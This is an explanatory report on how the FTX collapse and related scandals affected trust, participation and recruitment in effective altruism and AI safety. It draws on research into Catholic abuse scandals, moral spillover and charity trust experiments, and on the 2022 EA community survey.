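# How scandals affected trust, engagement and recruitment in effective altruism and AI safety

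## Effective altruism, AI safety and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence; the term also covers the people who do that work. From the mid-2010s, AI safety drew much of its money and many of its recruits from EA. In November 2022, the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt, and it emerged that its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, EA's best-known donor, had been taking customers' money. Other scandals followed. By 2026, AI safety and EA had become much more separate. People who lived through those years still disagree about how much the scandals contributed, because the release of ChatGPT and the AI developments that followed happened in the same period.

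### The movement and its organizations

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism (EA) to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from that group and from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours coined the name in 2012, when they set up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

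Effective altruism rests on the factual claim that attempts to do good differ enormously in how much they achieve. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while the governments of rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one. If that is right, choosing where to give matters far more than giving slightly larger amounts. Members therefore look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, which has led them to work on malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI. The introduction reports tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. Their average age was 32.4 in a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, and their youth is one reason why recruitment at universities matters so much to the events described below.

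CEA runs the main conferences, the online EA Forum, introductory courses and support for local groups. In 2022 both CEA and 80,000 Hours were legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that housed several EA projects. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said in the announcement that the couple had given over $4 billion through it (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

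### How AI safety came to lean on EA

AI became one of effective altruism's priorities largely because so few people were working on its dangers. *Effective altruism in depth* says the movement helped create the field of AI alignment, which works on getting AI systems to further human values even once they match or surpass people. Its examples are *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom; the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; and the alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the movement's own account of its achievements. The phrase "inspired by effective altruism" is vague, and the movement's influence is harder to trace than its funding.

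Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a tally of grant databases last updated in January 2025, puts its spending on the field at about $336 million, some 12% of its total giving. In 2023 it spent about $46 million, probably more than any other funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, was second with about $30 million. The tally covers only work on the risks of advanced AI, leaving out research on fairness, privacy or disinformation, and it concentrates on EA funds and the top AI companies, so its scope partly accounts for the large EA share. It also includes a rough estimate of $32 million a year for the safety teams inside four AI companies, and it cites an argument that universities contribute about as much as EA does. Unlike a safety team at DeepMind,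 nonprofits, independent researchers and students trying to get started relied on EA money.

People also came to AI safety largely through effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA grew a lot in the past year* describes university groups and conferences as having a strong record of getting people deeply interested in EA ideas and then into useful work. Some programs already trained people for AI safety directly, but they often relied on EA-linked money too. An open call for funding applications in early 2022 showed how narrow this recruitment was. The FTX Future Fund, a new EA-linked funder, received over 1,700 applications. Its staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the usual circles, but few applied. Most of the applications that interested them came from people already working in the fund's areas or from the EA community (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

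### The high point of 2022

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *TIME* put EA on its cover the same month. In *Cover story on EA in Time magazine*, a post for other members, TW123 (2022) noted with pleasure that the article's author had discovered EA through 80,000 Hours and taken the Giving What We Can pledge. A commenter congratulated MacAskill's publicists. The EA Forum was gaining readers. The number of university groups had roughly doubled since 2020, according to *Growth and engagement in EA groups*.

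Bankman-Fried's foundation was also providing a great deal of new money. It had launched the Future Fund in late February, and by its June update the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. In an unusually loose arrangement, the fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to grant at their own discretion, subject to a screening that usually took less than 72 hours. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The largest category by dollar value was EA itself, with $34 million. AI received $20 million across 76 grants.

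Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and some went to individuals for a summer of study or a change of career. When FTX failed, a good number of people in AI safety therefore learned that the source of their own stipend had collapsed. The funding overview estimates that by August the Future Fund had given the field about $32 million, or roughly 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on it in all of 2023. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* relays a much larger *New York Times* count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of that was a single investment in Anthropic, so the total is a poor guide to what the rest of the field stood to lose.

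### The collapse

- Early November 2022: news broke that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held a large part of its assets in a token that FTX itself had issued. FTX turned out to have less than $1 billion in liquid assets against $9 billion in liabilities, a figure that the EA Forum's *FTX collapse* page takes from the *Financial Times*.
- 10 November 2022: the Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter over possible "deception or dishonesty" at the company, as Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid.
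- 11 November 2022: FTX filed for bankruptcy.
- November 2023: a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024).
- 28 March 2024: Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and over $11 billion in forfeiture.
- 12 June 2026: a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, in the same week that he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

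According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, Bankman-Fried stole over $8 billion from customers and defrauded investors of more than $1.7 billion and lenders of more than $1.3 billion. Prosecutors dated the scheme from 2019 to 2022. The Future Fund opened in 2022, so it made all its grants during the fraud.

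The collapse of FTX first affected grantees financially. Many who had received grants after 11 August 2022 had to return the money through the bankruptcy process. Projects aimed at the long-term future also lost funding they had been counting on, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*.

The other problem was EA's close ties to Bankman-Fried, which the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, described. MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT and MacAskill advised him to go into "earning to give", which means taking highly paid work to donate the proceeds. MacAskill later advised the Future Fund, which committed $14 million to CEA and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he was also an adviser. Crary counts both sums as money for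 building EA's own institutions. That fits CEA better than Longview, since the Future Fund described the Longview grant as money to pass on to others, for work on nuclear weapons policy among other things. Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, also sat on the boards of Effective Ventures. Critics asked whether EA's habits of reasoning had encouraged the fraud, and whether its leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried.

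Members who explain a loss of trust usually cite some later episodes as well:

- Wytham Abbey (late 2022): members and journalists criticized Effective Ventures for having bought a manor house near Oxford as a conference venue, with about £15 million from Open Philanthropy.
- The Bostrom email (January 2023): Nick Bostrom apologized for an email of the 1990s in which he had used a racial slur and written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Many found the apology inadequate.
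- Owen Cotton-Barratt (February 2023): a prominent EA researcher, he resigned from the board of Effective Ventures in Britain after acknowledging that he was the unnamed man in one of the accounts in a *TIME* article on sexual harassment in EA.
- Nonlinear (September 2023): a post on the EA Forum set out accusations by two former workers that this small AI safety organization had mistreated them. Its founders denied it at great length.

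### What people feel, what they do and what they call themselves

On 15 December 2022, someone published an EA Forum post titled "I'm as approving of the EA community now as before the FTX collapse". The next day, someone using a throwaway account replied with a post whose title declared the opposite. Neither title shows whether its author kept donating or kept using the words "effective altruist". A scandal can change how people feel about a movement, what they do within it, and what they call themselves, and any one of these can change without the others. For example, a disillusioned member may keep up a pledge for decades, while someone who thinks as well of EA as ever may quietly take it off their CV.

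The best way to measure how an event changed people's feelings is to ask the same people the same question before and after it. Asking them afterwards how they used to feel is less reliable, because memory drifts toward present opinion. But most surveys of a movement reach only people who are still around to answer, which can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Suppose that 80 members rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10 and another 20 rate it at 3. The average is 7.0. If 15 of the unhappy members leave before the next survey, the average rises to 7.7, though nobody has changed their mind. Within five weeks of the bankruptcy, one member warned of this in a post suggesting that EA was undergoing "evaporative cooling", in which the most disaffected leave first and those who remain look more content or more committed.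 The distortion can also run the other way, if angry people are more likely to respond.

Records of donations, pledges, conference tickets and course applications don't depend on people describing their state of mind, but they also don't show why people acted. The scandal's effect is hard to isolate because FTX's money disappeared in the same week as its reputation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy. A student who stayed away from an EA conference in 2023 may have distrusted EA, failed to get a travel grant, or gone to an AI safety event instead. A scandal can even increase engagement. When a Forum user objected to CEA's cheerful review, *2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs*, CEA conceded that some of the growth was attention to FTX itself, though it attributed a "significant majority" to other things.

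Evidence about who uses the effective altruism label comes from organizations' names and websites, people's biographies, and surveys of whether respondents consider themselves effective altruists. Labels are easy to change, and a change may have little to do with shame about effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, which never had "effective altruism" in its name, gave its wish to work with more donors as a key reason for becoming Coefficient Giving.

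A scandal can also affect different measures of engagement at different times, because people join EA in stages. The engagement funnel is the series of stages from first contact with EA, through courses and events, to a career, pledge or donation, with some people dropping out at each stage. CEA plans its work around these stages, and *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy et al., 2026) sorts the people CEA reaches into tiers by how involved they are. If a scandal puts off newcomers, introductory courses will shrink within months, while conferences and job applications may hold up for a year or two because of people who joined earlier. If it drives out veterans, the courses may stay full while experienced staff become hard to find. Surveys of members will miss students who heard of EA only through Bankman-Fried's trial and stayed away from a first meeting because of it.

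## What research on earlier scandals found about trust and giving

Researchers had been measuring the damage from scandals in churches, charities and companies for years before FTX failed. The best evidence on members and donors comes from the Catholic Church in the United States. Thousands of abuse scandals broke there in different towns at different times, so economists could compare places where one had just broken with places where none had. Other researchers studied investors, film actors and online shoppers. Much of their work is about spillover and stigma by association. Spillover is the spread of a scandal's effects from the guilty organization to others of its kind. Stigma by association is the loss of standing that people or organizations suffer because of their link to a wrongdoer rather than their own acts.

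### Catholic parishes after the abuse scandals

In *Losing my religion*, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015) compiled data on 3,024 scandals from 1980 to 2010, including the address of each Catholic institution involved and the date of the first newspaper article. The articles usually appeared decades after the alleged abuse, so their timing probably had little to do with how a parish was doing when they came out. They tracked each zip code before and after its scandal and compared it with zip codes that had none at the time. On the main measures, the two groups had followed similar trends in the two years before the scandal, which makes it more credible that the scandal caused the changes that followed.

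The study's main measure of religious participation was the number of people working for religious establishments of any faith. In the long run, a scandal lowered this number by about 3%. Catholics made up roughly 30% of the population in affected counties, so if the whole decline was among Catholics, their participation fell by about 9%. The number of Catholic schools fell by 5.3%, and charitable donations itemized on tax returns fell by 1.3%. More than ten years later, these measures had not returned to their previous levels.

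The losses were slow to appear. Over roughly the first three years, religious employment fell by only about 1% and giving by 0.3%, and neither fall was statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone checking the donation figures after two years could easily have concluded that the scandal had done no harm. Bottan and Perez-Truglia offer several reasons for the delay. More victims, lawsuits and church sanctions often followed the first article. Some institutions could survive for a few years on their assets. Pupils already at a Catholic school may have stayed while fewer families enrolled children in the lowest grades, much as an engagement funnel can lose newcomers first.

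People's beliefs changed much less than their attendance. In survey data, Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no significant fall in belief in God, belief in an afterlife or trust in other people. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out small changes, but they rule out falls as large as the one in participation. Voting and responses to the census, which the researchers could measure more precisely, hardly changed.

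People gave less even though they were no less religious and no less trusting. Bottan and Perez-Truglia think this happened because some people stopped attending congregations, where members ask each other for money, notice who gives, and hear about causes that need help. Someone who stops attending may care about the poor as much as before but never be asked to give. This is an inference from the fact that beliefs held steady, and they acknowledge that the scandals may also have reduced giving directly, for instance by making people angry.

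The Catholic Church lost far more from missing donations than from lawsuits. The UCLA Anderson Review compares Bottan and Perez-Truglia's estimate of lost donations, up to $2.36 billion a year, with the roughly $3 billion the Church had paid in judgments and settlements over several decades.

Hungerman (2011), in *Substitution and Stigma*, studied where departing Catholics went. He matched the number of church officials newly accused in each state and year with nearly 22,000 responses to a national survey conducted between 1993 and 2006. Ten new accusations lowered the share of people calling themselves Catholic by about half a percentage point. At the average level of accusations from 2002 onward, that implies a loss of about 3% of all Catholics, or a little over 2 million people. Other faiths grew, and by Hungerman's rough calculation they received at least $3 billion in extra donations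 over the following five years. The gain may not have lasted, because Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that some Catholics joined another denomination in the first three years but later ended up with no religion.

Both studies probably understate the total damage, because they compare places with more scandal to places with less. If the *Boston Globe*'s 2002 reports put off Catholics equally in every state, neither method would detect that effect. Hungerman acknowledges this limitation in his own estimates.

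### Guilt by membership

People often judge individuals by what they know about their group. Pacific Standard's *Are Ties to a Notorious Institution a Career Killer?* describes an experiment in which participants read about Brett, an employee facing charges of corporate fraud, and Luke, who worked at the same firm but was not involved. The charges against Brett lowered participants' opinion of Luke and made them less likely to recommend hiring him. The lead researcher, Sawaoka, called this "moral spillover".

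A similar thing happened to Catholic parishes. Some scandals concerned the parish where the abuse had allegedly taken place, and others concerned the priest's current parish, where he might never have abused anyone. Bottan and Perez-Truglia found no significant difference between the two in how much participation or giving fell, so a parish could apparently suffer for employing an accused priest even if he had abused no one there.

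Scandals can also spill over to innocent organizations, as Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve (2009) found in their study of a scandal at the Swedish financial company Skandia. Greve later wrote that each mention of the scandal led Skandia's own customers to withdraw money, and that the company took three years to recover. He suggests that more mentions may have informed more people or exhausted more people's patience. Either way, a scandal that stays in the news for a year should do more harm than an equally bad one that the press drops after a week.

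Yet Hungerman found no sign that the abuse scandals had put people off other churches, at least in the short run. He had thought it quite possible that Protestants would start to worry about their own clergy or distrust religious authority in general. So blame spread from a priest to his parish, but apparently not to Baptists. The studies don't establish exactly how far blame spreads, but presumably it depends on which organizations people think of as the same kind of thing.

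### Keeping clear of tainted people

People may also avoid someone they consider innocent because they worry about what others will think. In the early 1950s, Hollywood's studios blacklisted about 300 actors, writers and others as suspected communists. According to Stanford GSB (2010), Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao found that people who were not on the list but had worked with someone who was saw their chances of finding work fall by 13%, even if they had worked together before the list existed. For actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer, the fall was 20%.

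Fame gave artists little protection when a co-worker was blacklisted. Those who had appeared in a top-ten film were 16% less likely to find work afterward, compared with 10% for similar artists in less successful films. Oscar winners did somewhat better than average, at 9%. This may have been because outsiders could more easily notice a well-known actor's connections. A producer who didn't suspect the actor could still worry that newspapers or audiences would.

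The same worry could lead supporters to leave a disgraced movement, or to stop mentioning it, while still agreeing with its ideas. The Hollywood figures don't show this directly, because they cover who got work but not why. They also come from a political purge backed by a congressional committee, so the effect is unlikely to be the same size in an ordinary scandal. The finding about old ties seems more likely to apply, because a person or organization that cuts its links after a scandal can't erase the past association, just as an actor could not undo a film made in 1946.

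### Why a charity's fall is steeper

People generally trust charities more than companies. When a scandal breaks, that trust could earn a charity the benefit of the doubt, or it could make the disappointment worse. In *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions*, Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2020) tested both possibilities in three experiments with 1,372 Americans. Participants read about an invented online clothing store, described as either a charity or a company. They rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 before and after learning of some wrongdoing.

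| Wrongdoing | Organization | Trust before | Trust after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by the chief executive | Charity | 5.62 | 2.14 | 3.48 |
| Fraud by the chief executive | Company | 4.78 | 2.13 | 2.65 |
| Directors buying sex in poor countries | Charity for women | 5.63 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Directors buying sex in poor countries | Charity for the environment | 5.69 | 3.61 | 2.08 |
| Directors buying sex in poor countries | Company | 4.88 | 3.30 | 1.58 |
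| Use of an abusive factory | Charity | 6.01 | 2.64 | 3.37 |
| Use of an abusive factory | Company | 5.06 | 2.36 | 2.70 |

Trust in the charity fell further than trust in the company every time, and participants' greater surprise at the charity's misconduct statistically accounted for much of the difference. But the charity never ended up less trusted than the company. It mostly lost the extra trust it had started with.

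The second experiment resembles the scandal at Oxfam, the British charity whose staff paid for sex in Haiti while working there after the 2010 earthquake. In the experiment, the women's charity lost its whole advantage over the company, while the environmental charity kept part of it. A movement that presents itself as unusually careful about ethics and evidence might likewise lose more from a scandal about dishonesty or poor judgment than from another kind of scandal.

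In the factory experiment, trust also fell much more among participants who read that the whole board had known about the conditions and done nothing than among those who read that only a site manager had known. This was true for both the charity and the company.

Hornsey and colleagues measured reactions to a fictional organization within minutes, among people with no ties to it. The effect on what people said they would do was less consistent than the effect on trust. Willingness to buy from the store fell more for the charity only in the fraud experiment, although willingness to recommend it fell more for the charity in the other two. Loyal supporters may also react differently from strangers. Earlier research that Hornsey and colleagues review suggests that people attached to a wrongdoer tend to play down the harm or blame circumstances. A movement's most committed members have the highest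 expectations and also the strongest motive to make excuses, and these experiments can't show which would affect their reactions more.

*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic review of research on scandals at charities. In a survey about sexual harassment reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 38% of American respondents said they would consider giving as much as before if the charity had dealt with the matter properly. That figure depends on the charity responding well, and it measures what people would consider, not what they gave. ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, summarizes a study of volunteers in which the moral gravity of a scandal significantly affected their willingness to donate but not their willingness to volunteer. People may therefore keep volunteering for an organization after they become reluctant to give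 it money.

### When distance from the culprit helps

Innocent organizations can gain from a scandal if people leaving the guilty one see them as a real alternative. After the Catholic scandals, Baptist churches gained significantly, although they are about as far from Catholicism as Protestant churches get. The Episcopal Church did not benefit the most, even though it is the Protestant church that most closely resembles the Catholic Church. In a 2007 survey that Hungerman used, only 2% of 3,251 former Catholics had become Episcopalians, and about four times as many had become Baptists.

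A dislike of anything that looked Catholic probably isn't the main reason the Episcopal Church suffered, because in Hungerman's data, former Catholics who had left for reasons other than the scandal had made similar choices. In a follow-up survey of 699 former Catholics, about a quarter named the scandal as an important reason for leaving. The most common reason was that they "just gradually drifted away".

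Some churches tried to manage how people classified them. The Presbyterian Church (USA) published a child safety policy in a pamphlet called "We Won't Let it Happen Here!". Rick Warren, the pastor of Saddleback, a very large Southern Baptist congregation, said his church played down its denomination because this made it easier to recruit people, particularly those with a Catholic background. Hungerman mentions both as anecdotes, and neither shows that the tactic worked. Saddleback is still an early example of an organization that kept its beliefs but played down its label, though that label was not the one the scandal had disgraced.

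### Differences between a church and a loose movement

The Catholic evidence is the strongest on giving and participation, but effective altruism differs from the Catholic Church in ways that affect almost every number above. Parishes have fixed locations, so researchers can compare towns affected by a scandal with unaffected ones. EA's members are scattered, do much of their talking online, and all heard about FTX in the same week, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. It is also hard to observe who leaves. Even the Catholic Church usually keeps counting people who have left, which is why Hungerman relied on surveys, and EA has no membership roll.

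It is also less clear who belongs to effective altruism than who belongs to a church. A church employs its priests, whereas Bankman-Fried was a donor. A movement without formal membership cannot expel a donor or prove that he never belonged, so observers can decide for themselves who counts as part of it.

EA's funding is also far more concentrated than Catholic giving, which fell because many households each gave a little less or stopped. In EA, a few very rich donors can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, and their decisions won't follow a statistical average. FTX's own money also vanished at once, before any other donor had reacted.

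Finally, most Catholics grew up in their religion, while EA recruits young adults who have usually known about it for only a few years. Bottan and Perez-Truglia caution that their finding that beliefs stayed stable when participation fell applies to adults, and that a change in participation earlier in life might matter more. Students who stay away from EA may therefore never adopt its beliefs.

### Predictions for effective altruism

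With those differences in mind, the earlier research suggests several things to look for after the FTX collapse:

- Participation should fall by more than belief does. People who drift away should still care about the same causes, but give less to them because nobody around them is asking.
- The full losses should take years to appear. In the Catholic data the long-run effect begins four years after a scandal, which for FTX means November 2026. If EA behaves more like Skandia, it should have recovered by about the end of 2025.
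- Newcomers should be the easiest to lose, along with people whose careers depend on the good opinion of outsiders. Committed members should split between those who make excuses and those who feel betrayed.
- Trust should fall further than it would in a company, because it started higher, and it should fall most among people who think that EA's leaders knew or should have known.
- Organizations that outsiders regard as part of EA should suffer even if they never took FTX's money. AI safety groups should suffer with them if people see AI safety as a branch of EA, and could gain recruits and donors if people see it as a separate field.
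- Distancing should work best for organizations that already looked different from EA and had few ties to it. It could backfire for those with well-documented ties, since a denial that a journalist can disprove in an afternoon gives people a new reason for distrust. This last prediction is the most speculative, because none of these studies tested it.

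## What members said in the first weeks after the collapse

When FTX went bankrupt, the research organization Rethink Priorities was already running the 2022 EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism. Some members therefore rated their satisfaction with the EA community before anyone outside FTX knew about the fraud, and others afterward. In December, Rethink Priorities and CEA added questions about FTX. The answers, which Rethink Priorities published in *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, are the fullest record of what members thought before most of the later scandals.

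### Who answered

People who took the EA Survey in December 2022 could go on to answer questions about FTX, and those who had already finished it could use a separate form. Both closed on 1 January 2023. Of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey, 1,012 answered the FTX questions. Another 300 used the separate form, for a total of 1,312 responses about FTX.

The subject doesn't seem to have put many people off. Sleegers and David Moss reported that 80.1% of those invited to answer the FTX questions agreed, compared with 83.1% who agreed to answer unrelated optional questions earlier in the survey period. If 1,012 people were 80.1% of those invited, then roughly 2,300 had completed the survey before the FTX questions were added. About one in eight of them, 300 people, came back to fill in the separate form. Because they made an extra effort to respond, they may have been unusually upset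 or unusually loyal.

Women and non-binary people were less likely than men to answer the FTX section (76.3% versus 81.9%), though they had been more likely to answer the earlier optional questions. Those who did answer were more worried than men on several points, so the results may slightly understate concern.

A larger uncertainty is who takes the EA Survey. Most respondents are moderately or highly engaged in the movement. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that a selection effect could have skewed the results in either direction. CEA's involvement may also have discouraged some critics from responding. CEA was one of the organizations that respondents rated, and the invitation said that a few of its employees would have access to the raw answers.

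### Two estimates of the fall in satisfaction

For the first estimate, respondents rated their current satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10, then rated what they remembered it being at the start of November. The current rating was 0.54 points lower on average, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

Of the 951 people who gave both satisfaction ratings, 53% reported no change, 43% reported a fall and 4% reported a rise. Among those whose satisfaction fell, two-thirds dropped one point and the rest dropped two to five points, so about one in seven of the 951 were at least two points less satisfied than before.

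Memory could have distorted these figures in either direction. People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones, which would hide part of the fall, but angry respondents might exaggerate how happy they used to be. For a follow-up a year later, *Updates on community health survey results*, Rethink Priorities asked people how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Those whose earlier answers the researchers could find had given an average rating of 7.4 at the time, but now remembered it as 6.9. That half-point gap is about as large as the whole fall estimated in December 2022. Six weeks is easier to remember than a year, though, and Rethink Priorities suggests that people may have been thinking of a later, gloomier moment, when more information had come out.

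The second estimate compared satisfaction ratings that people gave on different days, so it didn't depend on memory. Rethink Priorities could make this comparison because the EA Survey had opened before the crisis. It used a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve without assuming that the trend is a straight line. The curve fell after the crisis began, and Rethink Priorities later noted that more of the decline came some weeks after the collapse than right away. People who answered after 7 November gave an average rating of 6.99, compared with 7.26 in the previous EA Survey, in 2020. After adjusting for how engaged respondents were, Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction just before the collapse was slightly higher than in 2020.

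This method can mislead because different people answer on different days. Highly engaged members tend to take the survey early and are more satisfied, averaging 7.40 across the 2022 survey against 6.84 for the less engaged. Average satisfaction would therefore fall over the weeks even if nobody changed their mind. Rethink Priorities looked at each level of engagement separately and found that satisfaction fell at every level. This controls for engagement but not for other differences between early and late respondents. For example, the news about FTX may have prompted some unhappy people to take a survey they would otherwise have ignored.

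One of the researchers' colleagues noted that the curve seemed to slope down slightly before the collapse, as if satisfaction had already been declining. Sleegers replied that this was mostly a product of the smoothing. A smooth curve can't drop suddenly, so low ratings in late November and December pull it down a little too early. When the researchers used only the answers from before about 9 November, the slope disappeared.

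Sleegers conceded that the survey's design made it hard to prove what caused the fall, but thought it fair to blame FTX given the other answers. That seems right. The two methods have unrelated weaknesses. Ratings that people gave on the day don't depend on memory, and the order in which people took the survey can't affect how one person compares their own past and present. Both methods show a fall, so there almost certainly was one, though its exact size is much less certain.

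### Trust in leaders and belief in the principles

Respondents also said how much they agreed with several statements about the crisis. "Meta organizations" here means those that support the movement as a whole, such as CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The crisis has given me concerns about EA meta organizations | 58% |
| The crisis has given me concerns about the EA community and its norms | 55% |
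| The crisis has given me concerns about the leaders of meta organizations | 48% |
| The crisis has given me concerns about EA principles or philosophy | 25% |
| The community has responded well so far | 47% |
| The community should spend significant time on reflection, at the cost of other priorities | 47% |
| I want the community to look very different as a result | 39% |
| I am less likely to associate myself publicly with EA | 38% |
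| The crisis has substantially harmed my mental health in the short term | 13% |
| I expect it to harm my mental health substantially in the long term | 4% |

Far more people had doubts about EA's institutions than about its ideas. Sixty-six percent disagreed that the crisis had given them concerns about EA's principles. Similarly, American Catholics took part less in the Church after the abuse scandals but believed much as before.

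The percentages aren't all comparable, because some statements are much easier to agree with than others. A person can have "concerns" about CEA and still be happy to go to its conferences. Wanting the community to look "very different" is a much stronger position. One member complained at the time that wording like this discouraged them from using the ends of the scale. More than 39% would probably have agreed with a milder statement about reform.

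Members were divided about what to do next. Only 21% thought the community had responded badly, but about a third had no view either way. Thirty-seven percent disagreed with spending significant time on reflection, and 42% opposed making the community look very different, slightly more than supported it. In addition, 411 respondents wrote what they wanted to happen in the following months. One reader of the results later summarized the mood as a desire for more transparency, reflection and post-mortems.

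Thirty-one percent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA public figures or leaders. The question excluded employees of FTX and Alameda, so these respondents had lost trust in people who, as far as anyone knew, had taken no part in the fraud.

Trust in particular organizations held up better. Large majorities tended to trust each of the three that Rethink Priorities asked about, with Open Philanthropy highest, followed by 80,000 Hours and then CEA. But nobody had asked these questions before the collapse, so it's impossible to tell whether CEA came last because of FTX.

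In the survey, 38% of respondents said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. This may be the most important figure for the movement's future, though it isn't in the summary at the top of the published results. About half of this group agreed or strongly agreed with the statement, and the rest agreed only somewhat. Some had presumably come to think less of EA, and others may only have worried about what an employer or a colleague in government would think of the connection. Either way, members who would rather not mention EA won't bring in many new people, and EA relies on its members to do that.

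### Differences by cause, engagement and gender

People who prioritized global poverty and mental health, which the researchers labeled "neartermist" causes, reported more concern on all four questions about it than people who prioritized longtermist causes, which in this survey were AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other threats to humanity's survival. The neartermist group was also keener on big changes and less willing to associate with EA.

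In December 2022, members who gave priority to AI and other longtermist causes were, on average, less alienated than other members. This is a little surprising, since Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had mostly backed longtermist work, and longtermists lost more money when it closed. They did report more short-term harm to their mental health. One explanation is that longtermists were more satisfied with EA to begin with, and so had more goodwill toward it. Another is that members who worked on poverty already disliked the attention and money going to longtermism, and the FTX collapse confirmed their doubts. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that the people most worried about AI left EA because the scandal disgusted them more than it disgusted everyone else.

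Highly engaged members were more worried about meta organizations and their leaders, but less worried about EA's principles. Engagement made no clear difference to how worried members were about the community and its norms. Trust in Open Philanthropy rose with engagement. Trust in CEA and 80,000 Hours also rose with engagement, but dropped among the most engaged. Many of those people will have known the leaders personally or worked with them, so they had more reason to ask who had known what. They were still slightly less likely than others to want the community to look very different.

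One reader worried that if the people who wanted change were mostly less engaged, less longtermist and less likely to be men, and if they left when change didn't come, EA would end up as a smaller and more hardcore longtermist movement. Someone replied that the gap was small. On a scale from 1 to 7, mildly engaged respondents averaged around 4.2 for wanting a very different community and highly engaged ones around 3.7, both close to the middle. The statement also didn't specify how the community should differ, so two people who agreed with it may have wanted opposite things.

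The researchers combined women, non-binary respondents and those who described their gender in another way into one group, so that it was large enough to compare with men. This group was more concerned than men about EA's norms and principles, more in favor of reflection and large changes, and less impressed by the response so far. The two groups did not differ significantly in concern about leaders or in willingness to associate with EA. Differences by age and race were few and very small.

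None of these groups differed significantly in how much their satisfaction fell. For example, men were more satisfied than others before and after the collapse, but the two groups' ratings dropped by similar amounts.

### Was half a point a lot?

Rethink Priorities called the drop in satisfaction "significant, but small" and stressed that members still felt positive overall. CEA's leadership drew a similar conclusion in June 2023, partly from surveys of students and the general public, most of whom had never heard of EA. Many members thought this view was far too optimistic.

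Their best argument was that average satisfaction scores fall within a narrow part of the scale. One commenter on the EA Forum had only ever seen averages between about 7 and 9.5, and explained that anyone who would rate a community at 3 has usually left it. If so, a fall of 0.54 is more than a fifth of the usable range. The commenter's only evidence for that range was personal experience. If it is roughly right, EA was already near the bottom before FTX, since its average in 2020 was 7.26. Someone replied that people who care little about EA may also skip the survey, so those missing from it aren't necessarily the angriest.

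Statistical measures of the effect differ by a factor of about two, so they don't settle the matter. Carey (2023), in *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, wrote of EA's "reputational collapse" and, in the discussion that followed, put the fall at about 0.4 standard deviations. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary, was about 1.7 points in the 2022 survey, which would make the fall nearer to 0.3 standard deviations.

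Another analysis of the 951 paired ratings estimated the share of people who would say they had been more satisfied before the collapse if they had to choose between before and after. The result was about 0.7, where 0.5 would mean no effect. It is the sum of the 42.7% whose ratings fell and half of the 53.2% whose ratings stayed the same, which comes to 69.3%. This method counts how many people moved in each direction and ignores how far they moved, so it gives a large result when many people drop by one point, as they did here.

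Carey, who founded the EA Forum and was researching safe AI at Oxford, thought the other answers were worse than the satisfaction scores. More than half of a fairly enthusiastic sample now had concerns about EA's organizations and norms, and nearly a third had lost substantial trust in its leaders. Carey also suspected that the sample was missing the unhappiest people. Highly engaged members were more worried about leaders than less engaged ones, which Carey took as a sign that less engaged members with the same worries had left. It is also possible that highly engaged members knew more about the leaders.

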